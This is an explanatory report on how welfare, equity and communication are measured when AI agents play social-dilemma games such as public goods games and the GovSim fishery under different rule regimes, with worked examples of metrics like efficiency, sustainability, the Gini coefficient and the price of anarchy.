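# Welfare, equity and communication metrics in multi-agent social dilemmas under different rules

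## Social dilemmas, rule regimes and what is measured

A social dilemma is a situation, such as overfishing, in which each member of a group gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. Economists and psychologists have long studied these situations by having people play small games with the same structure, and computer scientists now put AI agents into those games as well. The earlier experiments used reinforcement-learning agents, programs that begin by acting at random and learn through trial and error which actions earn reward. Most recent ones use language-model agents. The experimenter describes the game in words to a model like those behind chatbots, and the model replies with a move and often a message to the other players. With either kind of agent, the experimenter can change the group's rules, run the game again and compare the results, but the quality of the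 comparison depends on the quality of the measures used.

### One round of a public goods game

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) uses a public goods game with six players, all run by the same language model. Each round, every player receives 10 tokens, chooses how many to contribute to a shared pool, and keeps the rest. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the six players, regardless of how much each contributed.

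If all six players contribute everything, the pool of 60 becomes 90 and each gets 15. If one contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, the pool of 50 becomes 75 and everyone's share is 12.5. The free-rider also keeps its 10 tokens and ends with 22.5. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 10.

| What the players do | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Group total |
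|---|---|---|---|
| All six contribute | 15 | – | 90 |
| Five contribute, one does not | 12.5 | 22.5 | 85 |
| One contributes alone | 2.5 | 12.5 | 65 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 10 | 60 |

A contributed token grows to 1.5, but only a sixth of that, 0.25, returns to the player who gave it. The giver therefore loses 0.75 of a token, whatever the others do, while the group gains 0.5. This dilemma exists for any multiplier between 1 and the number of players, here six. Above 6, the giver would also gain by contributing, and below 1, contributing would reduce the group's total. Niranjani and colleagues also ran the game at multipliers of 1.0 and 0.75, where the dilemma disappears and a high contribution rate no longer indicates that the group is doing well.

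Players can have two separate reasons to defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines them for two players who each either cooperate or defect. R is the reward when both cooperate, P is the payoff when both defect, T is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and at least one of two motives is present, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The six-player round above has both. Greed is present because a player surrounded by contributors gets 22.5 by free-riding and 15 by contributing. Fear is present because a player surrounded by free-riders gets 10 by free-riding and 2.5 by contributing. A rule can remove one motive without changing the other. For example, a credible promise that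 everyone else will contribute removes fear but not greed.

### A shared fishery

In a common-pool resource game, players harvest from a shared stock that regrows unless they overuse it, so the selfish act is to take too much instead of giving too little. The standard version for language models is the fishery in GovSim (the Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch and then fish simultaneously. Each agent's catch then becomes public, and the agents talk. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the cap. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and nobody catches anything again. A run lasts at most 12 months.

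When the lake holds its full 100 tons, five agents can take at most 10 tons each without reducing next month's stock, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. Doing this every month for a year gives each agent 120 tons. If one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10, only 40 tons remain, and the next month starts with 80 instead of 100. That agent gains 10 tons, but the stock that all five share is 20 tons smaller. If everyone takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and the game ends with 20 tons each. Several of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested, including Llama-3-8B, used up the whole stock in the first month of every run, though their agents did not take equal shares.

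An agent alone on the lake would face no dilemma, because anything it left would still be there for it next month. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) tested this in a related apple-picking game, where a single agent learned to harvest sustainably but groups of the same agents at first did not.

Later studies change the fishery in ways that affect how their results compare. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) draws the growth factor at random between 1 and 3 each cycle, so no fixed catch is always safe. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) makes each agent spend seven units a round to stay alive. In its harshest condition, the lake shrinks until its sustainable yield is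 28 units and the five agents need 35, so restraint alone cannot keep them all alive.

### Cooperation over time

An agent makes one decision in a single public goods round but up to twelve in the fishery, where each decision is made in light of the others' earlier actions and no single catch determines whether the agent is cooperative. Leibo and colleagues named this kind of game the sequential social dilemma. They treat cooperation and defection as properties of a policy, meaning an agent's whole way of choosing actions across the situations it meets. They add that real dilemmas allow degrees of cooperation, that players can react to a plan while it is being carried out, and that no player sees everything.

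Their definition keeps the four payoffs but measures them from play. The researcher picks one set of policies that count as cooperative and another that count as defecting, plays them against each other, and records the long-run reward for each pairing. If the resulting R, P, S and T satisfy the inequalities above, the game is a sequential social dilemma. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the version for larger groups, which compares the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes.

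Measurement first requires judgement when researchers decide which policies count as cooperative. In Gathering, one of the two games Leibo and colleagues built, two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a player for a while. Firing earns no direct reward, but removing the other player leaves the apples to the shooter. Leibo and colleagues counted how often a policy fired and treated rare firing as cooperation and frequent firing as defection. The formal definition needs two cut-off values, and a policy that falls between them counts as neither.

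In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt together. Measured as a table of payoffs, both Wolfpack and Gathering come out as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which greed and fear both push players towards defection. Yet Leibo and colleagues describe a factor that encourages cooperation in Gathering and discourages it in Wolfpack, so results from one game may not carry over to another, even when both have the same kind of payoff table.

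### Rule regimes

A rule regime is the set of rules a group plays under, covering who may do what, who decides, what is punished, who may speak, and how gains are shared. The experiments compare seven main regimes.

- No added rules. The agents have the game and nothing more, although "nothing more" varies. Rehm's ungoverned agents can still talk to each other, and the control groups of Niranjani and colleagues can both talk and punish.
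- Permission to talk. Piatti and colleagues ran their simulations with the monthly conversation and without it.
- Peer punishment. A player pays to reduce another player's wealth. In the public goods game of Niranjani and colleagues, each token spent takes 3 from the target.
- A leader. Faulkner and colleagues compare groups with no leader, with a fixed leader and with one whom the agents elect anew each cycle.
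- Unequal power. Perolat and colleagues ran a version of their game in which only one agent of twelve could force others out for a time. Rehm has a "dictator" condition, in which one agent can pass laws without a majority.
- Voted laws. Agents propose rules and adopt them by majority. In the experiments of Niranjani and colleagues they do so every ten turns, starting from a blank page.
- An imposed constitution. The agents find a list of written rules in their instructions and have no say in it. Niranjani and colleagues obtained theirs from an automated search, which wrote candidate lists, tried them out in simulated games and kept revising the better ones.

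Some of these rules change what agents can do or what happens when they do it, while others are only requests. The names of the regimes tend to hide this difference. *A Grammar of Institutions*, by Crawford and Ostrom, draws a similar distinction for human institutions. It sorts institutional statements into rules, which state a duty and a sanction for breaking it; norms, which state only the duty; and shared strategies, which only describe what people do. With AI agents, there is also the question of whether any code carries out the sanction.

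In Rehm's fishery, agents write each law as a short computer program that can set catch limits, levy penalties, move resources between accounts or expel a member. The environment tests the program on a copy of the game, puts it to a vote and, if it passes, runs it every round from then on. An agent under a catch limit cannot exceed it, even if it disagrees with the law. The experimenter also restricts the laws in advance. No law may create resources from nothing, and the environment raises any catch limit so low that it would force agents into poverty.

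The voted rules of Niranjani and colleagues are worded just as strictly. One group adopted a minimum and a maximum contribution and wrote that the system would "automatically" adjust anything outside the range. The simulation made no such adjustments, so each agent read the rule and decided whether to comply. In contrast, the game itself carries out the punish action. If three players each spend a token on punishing the free-rider in the round worked through above, its 22.5 falls to 13.5, less than the 15 it would have earned by contributing. The group's total also drops, from 85 to 73, because both the punishers and the free-rider lose tokens. The imposed constitution in that study is only text, but part of it tells agents to use the punish action, which the game does carry out.

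Leadership is advisory in all of Faulkner and colleagues' experiments. The winning candidate's agenda goes into every agent's instructions, but each agent then chooses its own catch in private. Agreements that agents reach in conversation are also advisory. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reprints an exchange in which four DeepSeek-V3 agents face a fifth agent, run by a smaller OpenAI model, that has been overfishing. The group works out that catching 10 tons each leaves 50 tons, which doubles to 100, and agrees on a 10-ton limit that the fifth agent will follow only if it chooses to.

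Advice often changes behaviour. But a group may do poorly under an advisory rule either because the rule was bad or because the agents ignored a good one. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter has to count how often the agents complied as well as measure the group's earnings. Two studies that both report on "voted penalties" may be measuring quite different things if only one of them enforces the penalties.

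### Why one number will not do

Reward is the natural measure of success for a single agent learning a task, and for a team whose members all receive the same reward. Du and colleagues call the choice of metric easy for such teams, because only one is available. Perolat and colleagues held that no single number can adequately track the state of a group with mixed motives, and proposed four measures. Efficiency is based on the total reward, equality on how evenly it is divided among agents, sustainability on how late in the run agents are still collecting it, and peace on how much of the time agents stay in play.

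The evidence came from the apple-picking game. Apples grow back faster when other apples are near, and a patch stripped bare stays bare until the run ends. Agents can "tag" one another with a beam, which removes the target for 25 steps. Over thousands of training runs, the group passed through three phases. At first the agents moved at random, apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its peak. The agents found no use for the beam and stopped using it, so peace rose. After about 900 runs, they had become such skilled harvesters that they stripped the orchard halfway through each run. At the low point, they collected less than half of what they had gathered when moving at random. From about run 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered, eventually to slightly above their starting level, because the agents had learned to tag each other. Tagging kept some of them out of play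 at any given time, which gave the apples time to regrow.

Total reward is nearly the same in the first and last phases, even though the group is at first peaceful because it has not yet learned to compete, and by the end keeps its orchard alive by constantly shutting members out. Equality is also worth measuring. When Perolat and colleagues added walls that made parts of the map easy to defend, the first agent to learn how to exclude the rest could take most of the reward.

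The public goods round shows the same thing more simply. Total earnings are only slightly lower with one free-rider (85) than with full cooperation (90), though the free-rider ends up with nearly twice as much as each of the other players. Evenness alone is also inadequate, because six players with 15 tokens each and six with 10 each get the same perfect score.

Some researchers still add several measures into one score. The game does not supply the weights for such a score, so researchers must decide how much each measure matters. Piatti and colleagues repeated the 2017 argument when they built GovSim, and they report six measures for each model. Du and colleagues found that researchers in the field all use the total reward or its average, but agree little on how else to measure cooperation, and that many of the measures fit only one game.

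Measures for comparing rule regimes fall into three families. Welfare measures describe how well the group does as a whole and whether it can sustain this, and conflict usually counts against it. Equity measures describe how evenly gains and burdens are shared. Communication measures describe how much the agents talk, about what, and to what effect. Perolat and colleagues did not need communication measures because their agents could not bargain or make promises. Language-model agents, by contrast, mostly negotiate between moves. An automated count classed 62% of the dialogue in GovSim as negotiation. Other things being equal, more welfare is better, and for most purposes so is more equality, but more talk does not in itself make a group better off. Messages are evidence about how a regime produced its result, and where sending one takes the place of a move, the agent loses that move.

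## Measuring welfare: totals, efficiency and survival

Nearly every welfare measure in these experiments is based on the return, the total reward one agent collects over a whole run. Researchers add the returns together, measure how long the rewards continued, or divide the total by a benchmark for what the group could have earned. The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking of two groups.

### Total and average return

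Write R₁ for the return of the first agent, R₂ for the second, and so on up to N agents. The simplest measure of welfare is their sum:

U = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) calls this utilitarian welfare, because a unit of reward counts the same whoever receives it. The "utilitarian metric" of Perolat and colleagues is almost the same. Their text describes an average over players, but their formula divides the sum by the number of time steps, which gives the group's reward per step. Among later studies, *Fairness over Equality* (2026), which trains reinforcement-learning agents, divides by the number of agents. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses "total gain" for the sum over all agents, while *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same term for the average per agent.

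A perfect year in the GovSim fishery, in which five agents together catch 50 tons every month, therefore scores 600 tons as a sum, 120 as an average per agent and 50 by the 2017 formula. Within one study, where every group has the same size and number of rounds, the regimes rank the same under all three versions. Anyone comparing two studies has to convert their results to the same version first.

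A total doesn't show who got what or how much of the resource is left when the run stops. Suppose a group catches 50 tons a month for eleven months, then empties the lake in the twelfth by catching the remaining 100. It ends with 650 tons, 50 more than a group that catches 50 tons every month and leaves the lake full. The extra catch is a real gain if the run represents a fishery that is closing down, but if it represents one year of a fishery that continues, the group has raised its score by destroying its livelihood.

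### Sustainability and survival

Perolat and colleagues measured timing separately, using a metric called sustainability. It is the average time at which each agent receives a positive reward, averaged over all agents. In a twelve-month fishery where everyone catches something every month, sustainability is 6.5. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, it is 1.

The measure remains in use. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), in which language models write the programs that control the agents, interprets a higher value as meaning that resources remain available later. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) and *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) also score their groups on the four measures from 2017. *Fairness over Equality* describes sustainability as how evenly rewards are spread over time, but the formula doesn't quite measure this. Agents that collected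 nothing until the last month would score 12, well above the 6.5 for a steady harvest. The formula also depends only on when an agent collects something, so a month with one ton counts as much as a month with fifty.

The usual measures for language-model agents come from GovSim. Piatti and colleagues define survival time as the last month in which the stock is above the collapse threshold, and survival rate as the share of runs that reach the full twelve months. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) and *Relational Priors* use both and combine them with other measures into one score. *Theory of Scene* reports survival as a percentage of the twelve rounds. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) uses a stricter version of survival time, which also ends when the first agent starves. The stricter version is better where agents need to eat, because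 agents who starve stop fishing, and the lake may stay full as a result.

Survival time and survival rate are more informative together, because mean survival time alone doesn't show how many runs collapsed. In GovSim, GPT-4o's groups lasted 9.3 months on average, but eight of the fifteen runs (53.3%) survived all twelve months, so the other seven must have collapsed after about six months on average. The twelve-month cap also hides differences between surviving groups, because a group one month from collapse and a group that could fish indefinitely both score 12.

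### Overuse

Survival measures whether a group depleted its resource, and over-usage is meant to measure how it did so. Piatti and colleagues define the sustainability threshold as the largest total catch by the group that leaves next month's stock no smaller. For a full lake of 100 tons, the threshold is 50 tons. Over-usage is the share of actions in which a single agent's catch exceeds this group threshold.

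This definition is strangely strict, since a single agent must take more than the threshold for the whole group to count as overusing the lake. If five agents take 20 tons each, they empty the lake, but the formula counts none of them as overusing it. The measure did pick out the cruder models of 2024, some of which took most of the stock at once. In Rehm's runs with newer models, it never exceeded 1.08% of harvests under any regime, so it could not distinguish between them. Rehm replaced it with overshoot, the share of rounds in which the group's combined catch exceeds half the stock. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, kept an individual measure but compared each agent's catch with an equal share of the threshold, to see which agents were responsible for overuse.

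The three definitions give different verdicts on the same month. Here five agents fish a full lake:

| Catches (tons) | Agents above the whole group's threshold (50) | Agents above an equal share (10) | Group above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | none | all five | yes |
| 30, 5, 5, 5, 5 | none | one | no |
| 60, 5, 5, 5, 5 | one | one | yes |

In the middle row, the lake recovers fully, so the "overuse" there is a matter of fairness rather than depletion. All three versions count how often the limit is exceeded but ignore the amount, so exceeding it by one ton counts the same as exceeding it by fifty. Because the threshold is half of the remaining stock, a group that has already depleted its lake can harvest what is left for years without this counting as overuse.

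### Efficiency against a benchmark

Studies that follow Perolat and colleagues often use "efficiency" for the total reward itself. Piatti and colleagues use it for a fraction of a benchmark, which is the sense this report keeps. Their benchmark is the sustainable catch from a full lake, 50 tons, taken in every one of the twelve months:

efficiency = 1 − max(0, 600 − total catch) / 600

Efficiency in GovSim is the total catch divided by 600 tons, capped at 1. Groups that emptied the lake in the first month still scored 16.7%, because the first 100 tons are a sixth of 600, so a score of 17% indicates complete failure. Efficiency also adds almost no information beyond total gain. GPT-4o's reported efficiency of 55.0% is its average gain of 66.0 units per agent divided by 120, the gain per agent in a perfect run. The same division works for the other models, so leading on both measures amounts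 to a single result.

Five imaginary years on the same lake show how the measures behave together:

| What the group does | Total catch | Survival time | Sustainability | Overshoot | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 50 every month | 600 | 12 | 6.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Takes 50 for eleven months, then all 100 | 650 | 12 | 6.5 | 8% | 100% |
| Takes 94 at once, then 6 every month | 160 | 12 | 6.5 | 8% | 27% |
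| Takes all 100 in the first month | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 17% |
| Never fishes | 0 | 12 | undefined | 0% | 0% |

The second and third groups have the same survival time, sustainability and overshoot, but the second catches four times as much, so only the total and the efficiency distinguish them. Efficiency cannot distinguish the first two groups, because its ceiling hides the final grab. *The Role of Social Learning* avoids this by omitting the ceiling and averaging the ratio of harvest to optimum across rounds, which would give the second group a score of 1.08.

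### When efficiency rises and payoff falls

In the fishery, an agent's reward is its catch, so a larger sustainable catch means more welfare. Borah's simulation, SovSim (Sovereignty over the Commons Simulation), keeps GovSim's efficiency formula but takes its payoffs from Cox, Ostrom and Walker's laboratory experiment with people, and the formula does not suit those payoffs.

Four agents share a pool worth $120 for twelve rounds. In the symmetric version, each takes between $0 and $30 a round, and whatever remains doubles, up to $120. What an agent earns in a round is

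payoff = own extraction / 3 + what remains in the pool / 4

An agent therefore earns a quarter of every dollar left in the pool. If it takes one more dollar, it gains a third of a dollar but loses that quarter, for a net gain of one twelfth. The other three agents lose a quarter each, so the group loses two thirds of a dollar overall. The group earns the most when no agent takes anything.

If the group takes Z dollars from a full pool, it earns Z/3 + (120 − Z), or 120 − 2Z/3. At the "sustainable" extraction of 60, it earns 80 a round, or 960 over twelve rounds. If it takes nothing, it earns 120 a round, or 1,440 over twelve rounds, which Borah gives as the maximum payoff. The efficiency benchmark, however, is 12 × 60 = 720 dollars of extraction, so a group that takes 60 every round scores a perfect 1.0 and a group that earns the maximum payoff scores 0.

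As long as the pool refills completely each round and extraction stays within the benchmark, one measure determines the other:

total payoff = 1,440 − 480 × efficiency

The equation gives an average payoff of 1,052 for GPT-4o's groups, which had an efficiency of 0.809, and 1,032 for GPT-4o-mini's, which had an efficiency of 0.851. Both equal the averages Borah reports. GPT-5 had a perfect efficiency of 1.000 and earned 925.

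| Group | Efficiency | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes nothing (calculated) | 0 | 1,440 |
| GPT-4o | 0.809 | 1,052 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.851 | 1,032 |
| Takes 60 every round (calculated) | 1.000 | 960 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 925 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 920 |

GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B earned less than the 960 of steady extraction, probably because their agents took the whole pool in the last round. Eleven rounds at 80 and a final round at 40 add up to 920, which is what Llama-3.3-70B's groups earned in every run. Its agents also took more than an equal share in 8.3% of their actions, or one in twelve, which fits overuse in the last round alone. In that case they would have extracted 780 dollars against a benchmark of 720, and the ceiling would reduce the resulting score to 1.000.

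Borah marks both payoff and efficiency as "higher is better", but among groups that keep the pool full, higher payoff means lower efficiency. When Borah reran GPT-4o at four temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), ranking the temperatures by payoff gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by efficiency. The choice of measure can also change whether a rule appears to help. Letting one agent act as a king, free to take whatever the others left, raised the efficiency of GPT-4o's groups from 0.809 to 0.966 but cut their payoff from 1,052 to 953.

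Efficiency still detects collapse in SovSim, since groups that lose the pool early score badly on both measures. But surviving doesn't guarantee a high payoff. Gemma-3-27B's groups lasted all twelve rounds in every symmetric run and extracted less than GPT-4o's, yet they earned only 694. Their pool must have been well below $120 much of the time.

### The best joint outcome and the price of anarchy

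One remedy is to divide welfare by the highest total the group could have reached. In SovSim that maximum is 1,440, which would give GPT-4o a score of 0.73 and GPT-5 a score of 0.64. A related ratio in game theory is the price of anarchy. Its standard definition is the best joint welfare divided by the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. *Distance Preservation Games* (2025) adapts this definition to agents choosing locations. Dividing by the welfare of the best equilibrium instead gives the price of stability.

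In the public goods round with six players, full contribution yields 90 tokens and universal free-riding yields 60, so the price of anarchy is 1.5. In an isolated round of SovSim, self-interest leads every agent to take its $30, and the ratio is 120/40 = 3. The ratio has no general upper limit, and *Cities at Play* (2026) gives an example from urban planning in which the only equilibrium delivers almost no welfare compared with the optimum. These ratios are properties of the game and don't depend on which agents play it.

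Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, use "price of anarchy" for a different quantity. In their simulation, 225 language-model agents choose where to live among nine blocks, each with room for 50. An agent's utility rises with the density of its block, reaches 1 when the block is half full, and then declines more slowly. Total utility peaks at 225, when each block holds 25 agents. Once the agents have mostly stopped moving, Li and colleagues divide their total utility by 225. The result is a measure of efficiency, so higher values are better, whereas higher values of the standard ratio are worse.

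Without a message board, groups run by o1-mini and o3-mini reached about 0.856, while Gemini-2.5-pro and two DeepSeek models reached 1.0. Li and colleagues warn that a high score can hide a very uneven city, and a simple calculation supports them. If one block is empty and the agents are divided among the other eight, 28 or 29 to a block, each agent has a utility of 0.92 or 0.94 and the group scores 0.94. Nobody will move to the empty block, because its first resident would get only 0.04. With two blocks empty, the score is still 0.857, very close to the o1-mini and o3-mini results.

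### The planner's path and open access

With a resource that regrows, the best joint outcome also depends on how much the future counts. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) shows this with four copies of a model acting as electricity users, who generate some of their own power by day and need 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) each at night. After using their own surplus, the four together still need 11 kWh a round from a shared reserve, which refills fastest when it is half full. The refill rate varies between conditions. In the scarcest, the reserve can replace at most 9.17 kWh a round, so the agents must switch off some demand or the reserve will shrink.

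The main outcome is the reserve gap, the proportion by which the reserve falls short of its half-full level in each round, averaged over the 24 rounds. Rounds at or above that level count as zero. The researchers also computed two benchmark paths through the same environment. In the first, a social planner chooses one policy for all four agents to maximise the group's service over time. In the second, called open access, each agent chooses the policy that serves it best, given what the others do. Both calculations need a discount factor, the weight of service one round later relative to service now.

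At a discount factor of 0.95, both benchmarks keep the reserve gap at zero in every condition, so even purely selfish agents would preserve the reserve if they were patient enough. At 0.90 and the greatest scarcity, the planner still preserves it, but open access drains it, leaving a gap of 0.582. The actual groups had gaps of 0.394 (GPT-5.4-mini), 0.455 (Gemini-3.1-flash-lite) and 0.576 (Grok-4.3).

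All three models failed compared with the planner, and the failure was avoidable. They also did worse than selfish but patient agents would have. Grok-4.3 did about as well as selfish agents with a discount factor of 0.90, and the other two models did better. Service ten rounds away is worth 60% of present service at a discount factor of 0.95 and 35% at 0.90, and nothing in the simulation determines which discount factor is right. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude only that the groups behave like impatient optimisers, and they don't claim to have measured any model's patience.

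The search behind their benchmarks covers only policies that contribute, switch off and request constant fractions, and the open-access solution is approximate. Both calculations also assume an endless future, whereas the runs stop after 24 rounds. This difference matters because the reserve gap measures a stock, not the service the agents received. Over a whole run, the four agents need 960 kWh at night. At the greatest scarcity, they took an average of between 17 and 40 kWh, or 2 to 4% of that need, from the utility grid because the reserve had run short. More than nine tenths of this grid energy came in the second half of the run, so a longer run would probably look much worse, but the loss of service within 24 rounds was small. The benchmark calculations also count demand that the agents chose to switch off as a loss, at half the weight of grid energy. The reserve gap and the physical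 costs reported beside it leave this demand out, so a group could score well on all of them by switching off much of its demand.

### Gross cooperation and net welfare

Rules that make agents cooperate often cost something to enforce, and a measure of cooperation alone leaves that cost out. In the public goods round with one free-rider, three tokens spent on punishment cut the group's total from 85 to 73 and left the contribution rate at five in six. The 85 is gross welfare and the 73 is net:

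net welfare = earnings from the game − tokens spent on punishing − tokens destroyed by punishment

With the same numbers, each token spent on punishment costs the group 4 tokens, the one spent and the three it destroys, while each extra token contributed adds only 0.5. The group therefore breaks even once each token spent on punishment has brought in 8 more tokens of contributions. If spending three tokens on punishment turns the free-rider into a full contributor, the group gains 5 tokens a round and recovers the 12-token cost in the third round. Contribution rates alone would make punishment look successful from the first round. Experiments can test how often groups recover the cost in practice.

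A fine reduces the group's total resources only if it destroys them instead of transferring them. In Rehm's fishery, the environment cancels a law's changes to the agents' accounts and the common treasury unless they add up to zero, so a fine moves resources without changing the total. Two regimes with equally harsh fines can therefore differ widely in net welfare, depending on whether the fined resources are transferred or destroyed.

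In the apple-picking game of Perolat and colleagues, total return already reflects the losses from enforcement, so there is no need to subtract them. Some earlier experiments with people let participants pay a fee to fine one another, which changed only the scores. The game replaces the fee with a beam. The shooter loses the time it spends chasing and aiming, and the target loses the apples it could have harvested while out of play. Total return does not show how much enforcement took place, but the peace measure does, as the average number of agents in play at any step. If it is 9 in a group of 12, a quarter of the group's time is spent in time-outs. That time is hard to count as a pure loss, since the apples grow back while those agents are away.

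## Measuring equity: the Gini coefficient, the worst-off and the burden of work

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes and wealth, is the usual measure of how evenly a group divides its rewards. Some studies also use it to measure how evenly the group divides its work.

### From gaps between members to one number

The calculation begins with the gap between the returns of every two members. For N agents with returns R₁ to R_N:

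G = (sum of |R_i − R_j| over every i and j) / (2 × N × total return)

The sum counts each pair of members twice. Dividing it by N² gives the average gap between the returns of two members picked at random. Dividing that gap by the average return expresses it as a proportion, and halving the result keeps it below 1. This gives the Gini coefficient, G, and equality is E = 1 − G. Perolat and colleagues used this formula for their apple-picking agents in 2017. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses the same formula.

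Take four agents with returns of 25, 8, 8 and 8. The richest is 17 ahead of each of the others, who are level with one another. The gaps add up to 51, or 102 counted from both sides, and the total return is 49. So G = 102 / (2 × 4 × 49) = 0.26, and E = 0.74. Here is that group, B, beside two others:

| Society | Returns | Total | E | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 1.00 | 5 |
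| B | 25, 8, 8, 8 | 49 | 0.74 | 8 |
| C | 30, 30, 1, 1 | 62 | 0.53 | 1 |

C has the highest total, A is the most equal, and B has the highest return for its poorest member. Everyone in B is better off than anyone in A, yet A has the higher E. Someone choosing between A and B without knowing which place they would get would have a reason to pick A only if they minded being behind others more than being poor.

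E can rise even when a rule harms some members and helps nobody. In the public goods round with one free-rider, five players end with 12.5 tokens and one with 22.5, which gives an E of 0.90. If three players then spend a token each on punishing the free-rider, the six returns become 11.5, 11.5, 11.5, 12.5, 12.5 and 13.5, and E rises to 0.97. Four players have lost tokens and two have the same number as before, but the punishment would look like an improvement in a study that reported only E.

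### The worst-off member

The last column of the table reflects the philosopher John Rawls's argument that an unequal society should give priority to those who benefit least. This maximin principle favours the arrangement in which the worst-off member does best, which here is B.

E is a poor substitute for this minimum. Four agents with returns of 16, 16, 16 and 0 have an E of 0.75, slightly above B's 0.74, although one of them has nothing and B's poorest member has 8. The scores are close because the gaps are of similar size in both groups, and the formula does not distinguish one member far ahead of the rest from one far behind.

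In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) built the maximin principle into the rewards of learning agents called RAWL·E agents. Four agents gather berries on a grid, eat them to stay healthy, and can throw them to one another. In one version, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others. A RAWL·E agent earns 0.4 when its action improves the position of the worst-off agent, and loses 0.4 when it passes up a chance to do so. Baseline agents do not receive this reward or penalty, but both kinds earn 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent.

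Woodgate and colleagues report the minimum beside the Gini coefficient and the total, and they calculate all three for two outcomes. One is the number of berries an agent has eaten. The other is well-being, an estimate of how many days it has left to live, based on its health and the berries in its bag. These are the averages for the allotment version, with the Gini coefficients converted to E:

| Measure | Baseline | RAWL·E |
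|---|---|---|
| Equality of well-being | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Equality of berries eaten | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Fewest berries eaten | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |

The RAWL·E agents did better in every row, and greater equality did not reduce the total here. But over 2,000 simulated episodes, the differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. The evidence that the worst-off agent did better therefore rests on well-being, which the bonus rewards directly. The gain in berries eaten, which the bonus rewards only indirectly, may be due to chance.

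The minimum also has weaknesses. It depends only on the worst-off agent, so B scores no better than a group in which all four agents have 8. One agent that fails for an accidental reason, such as a misread instruction, can reduce the group's score to zero.

The results also depend on whether the metrics are computed before or after averaging over runs. Suppose two agents earn 10 and 0 in one run and 0 and 10 in the next. The average of the two minimums is 0, which measures how badly the worst-off agent does in a typical run. The minimum of the two agents' averages is 5, which measures whether the rules put a particular agent at a disadvantage. Similarly, E is 0.5 in each run but 1 when computed from the agents' averages.

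### Who does the work

In some dilemmas, the group depends on work that only some members do, as in Cleanup, a game Hughes and colleagues built. Agents earn reward by collecting apples in a field, but the apples stop growing when waste fills a nearby river. Cleaning the river earns nothing and takes an agent away from the apples. Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents that lost reward for being ahead of others, and in the successful groups, two members consistently did much of the cleaning. If those two did all of it in equal shares, applying the Gini formula to each agent's hours of work instead of reward would give an equality of 0.4.

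Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, measured how evenly agents shared the work of cleaning. They counted how often each agent cleaned and calculated the equality of labour, M, as one minus the Gini coefficient of those counts. They trained pairs of agents on a hard version of Cleanup in which cleaning fails half the time, repeating the training ten times for each kind of agent. Selfish agents received only their own reward, while others received the average of the pair's rewards. Inequity-averse agents lost reward for earning more or less than their partner, and a new kind of agent combined concern for the other's reward with a preference for equal rewards.

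| Agents | Reward per step | Cleaning per step | Equality of labour | Reward per unit of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 1.03 |
| Rewarded with the average | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The pairs whose agents each received the pair's average reward did nearly as much cleaning as the best pairs, but together they earned 42% less. In all ten runs, one agent cleaned while the other collected apples, and specialising in this way was inefficient in this game.

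The inequity-averse pairs show that rewards can be fairly even when labour is not. Wei and colleagues explain that the free-rider mostly left some of the apples to the cleaner instead of taking up cleaning. Whether this is unfair depends on what the cleaner loses by working. In Cleanup it loses time, and its return already reflects the apples it had no time to collect, so a cleaner with an equal return has been compensated. The same is true of the public goods game, where payoffs already deduct contributions. M is more useful where the returns leave out some of the burden of work. It can also show how far a group depends on one member, since a pair with an M of 0 would lose its apples if its only cleaner stopped.

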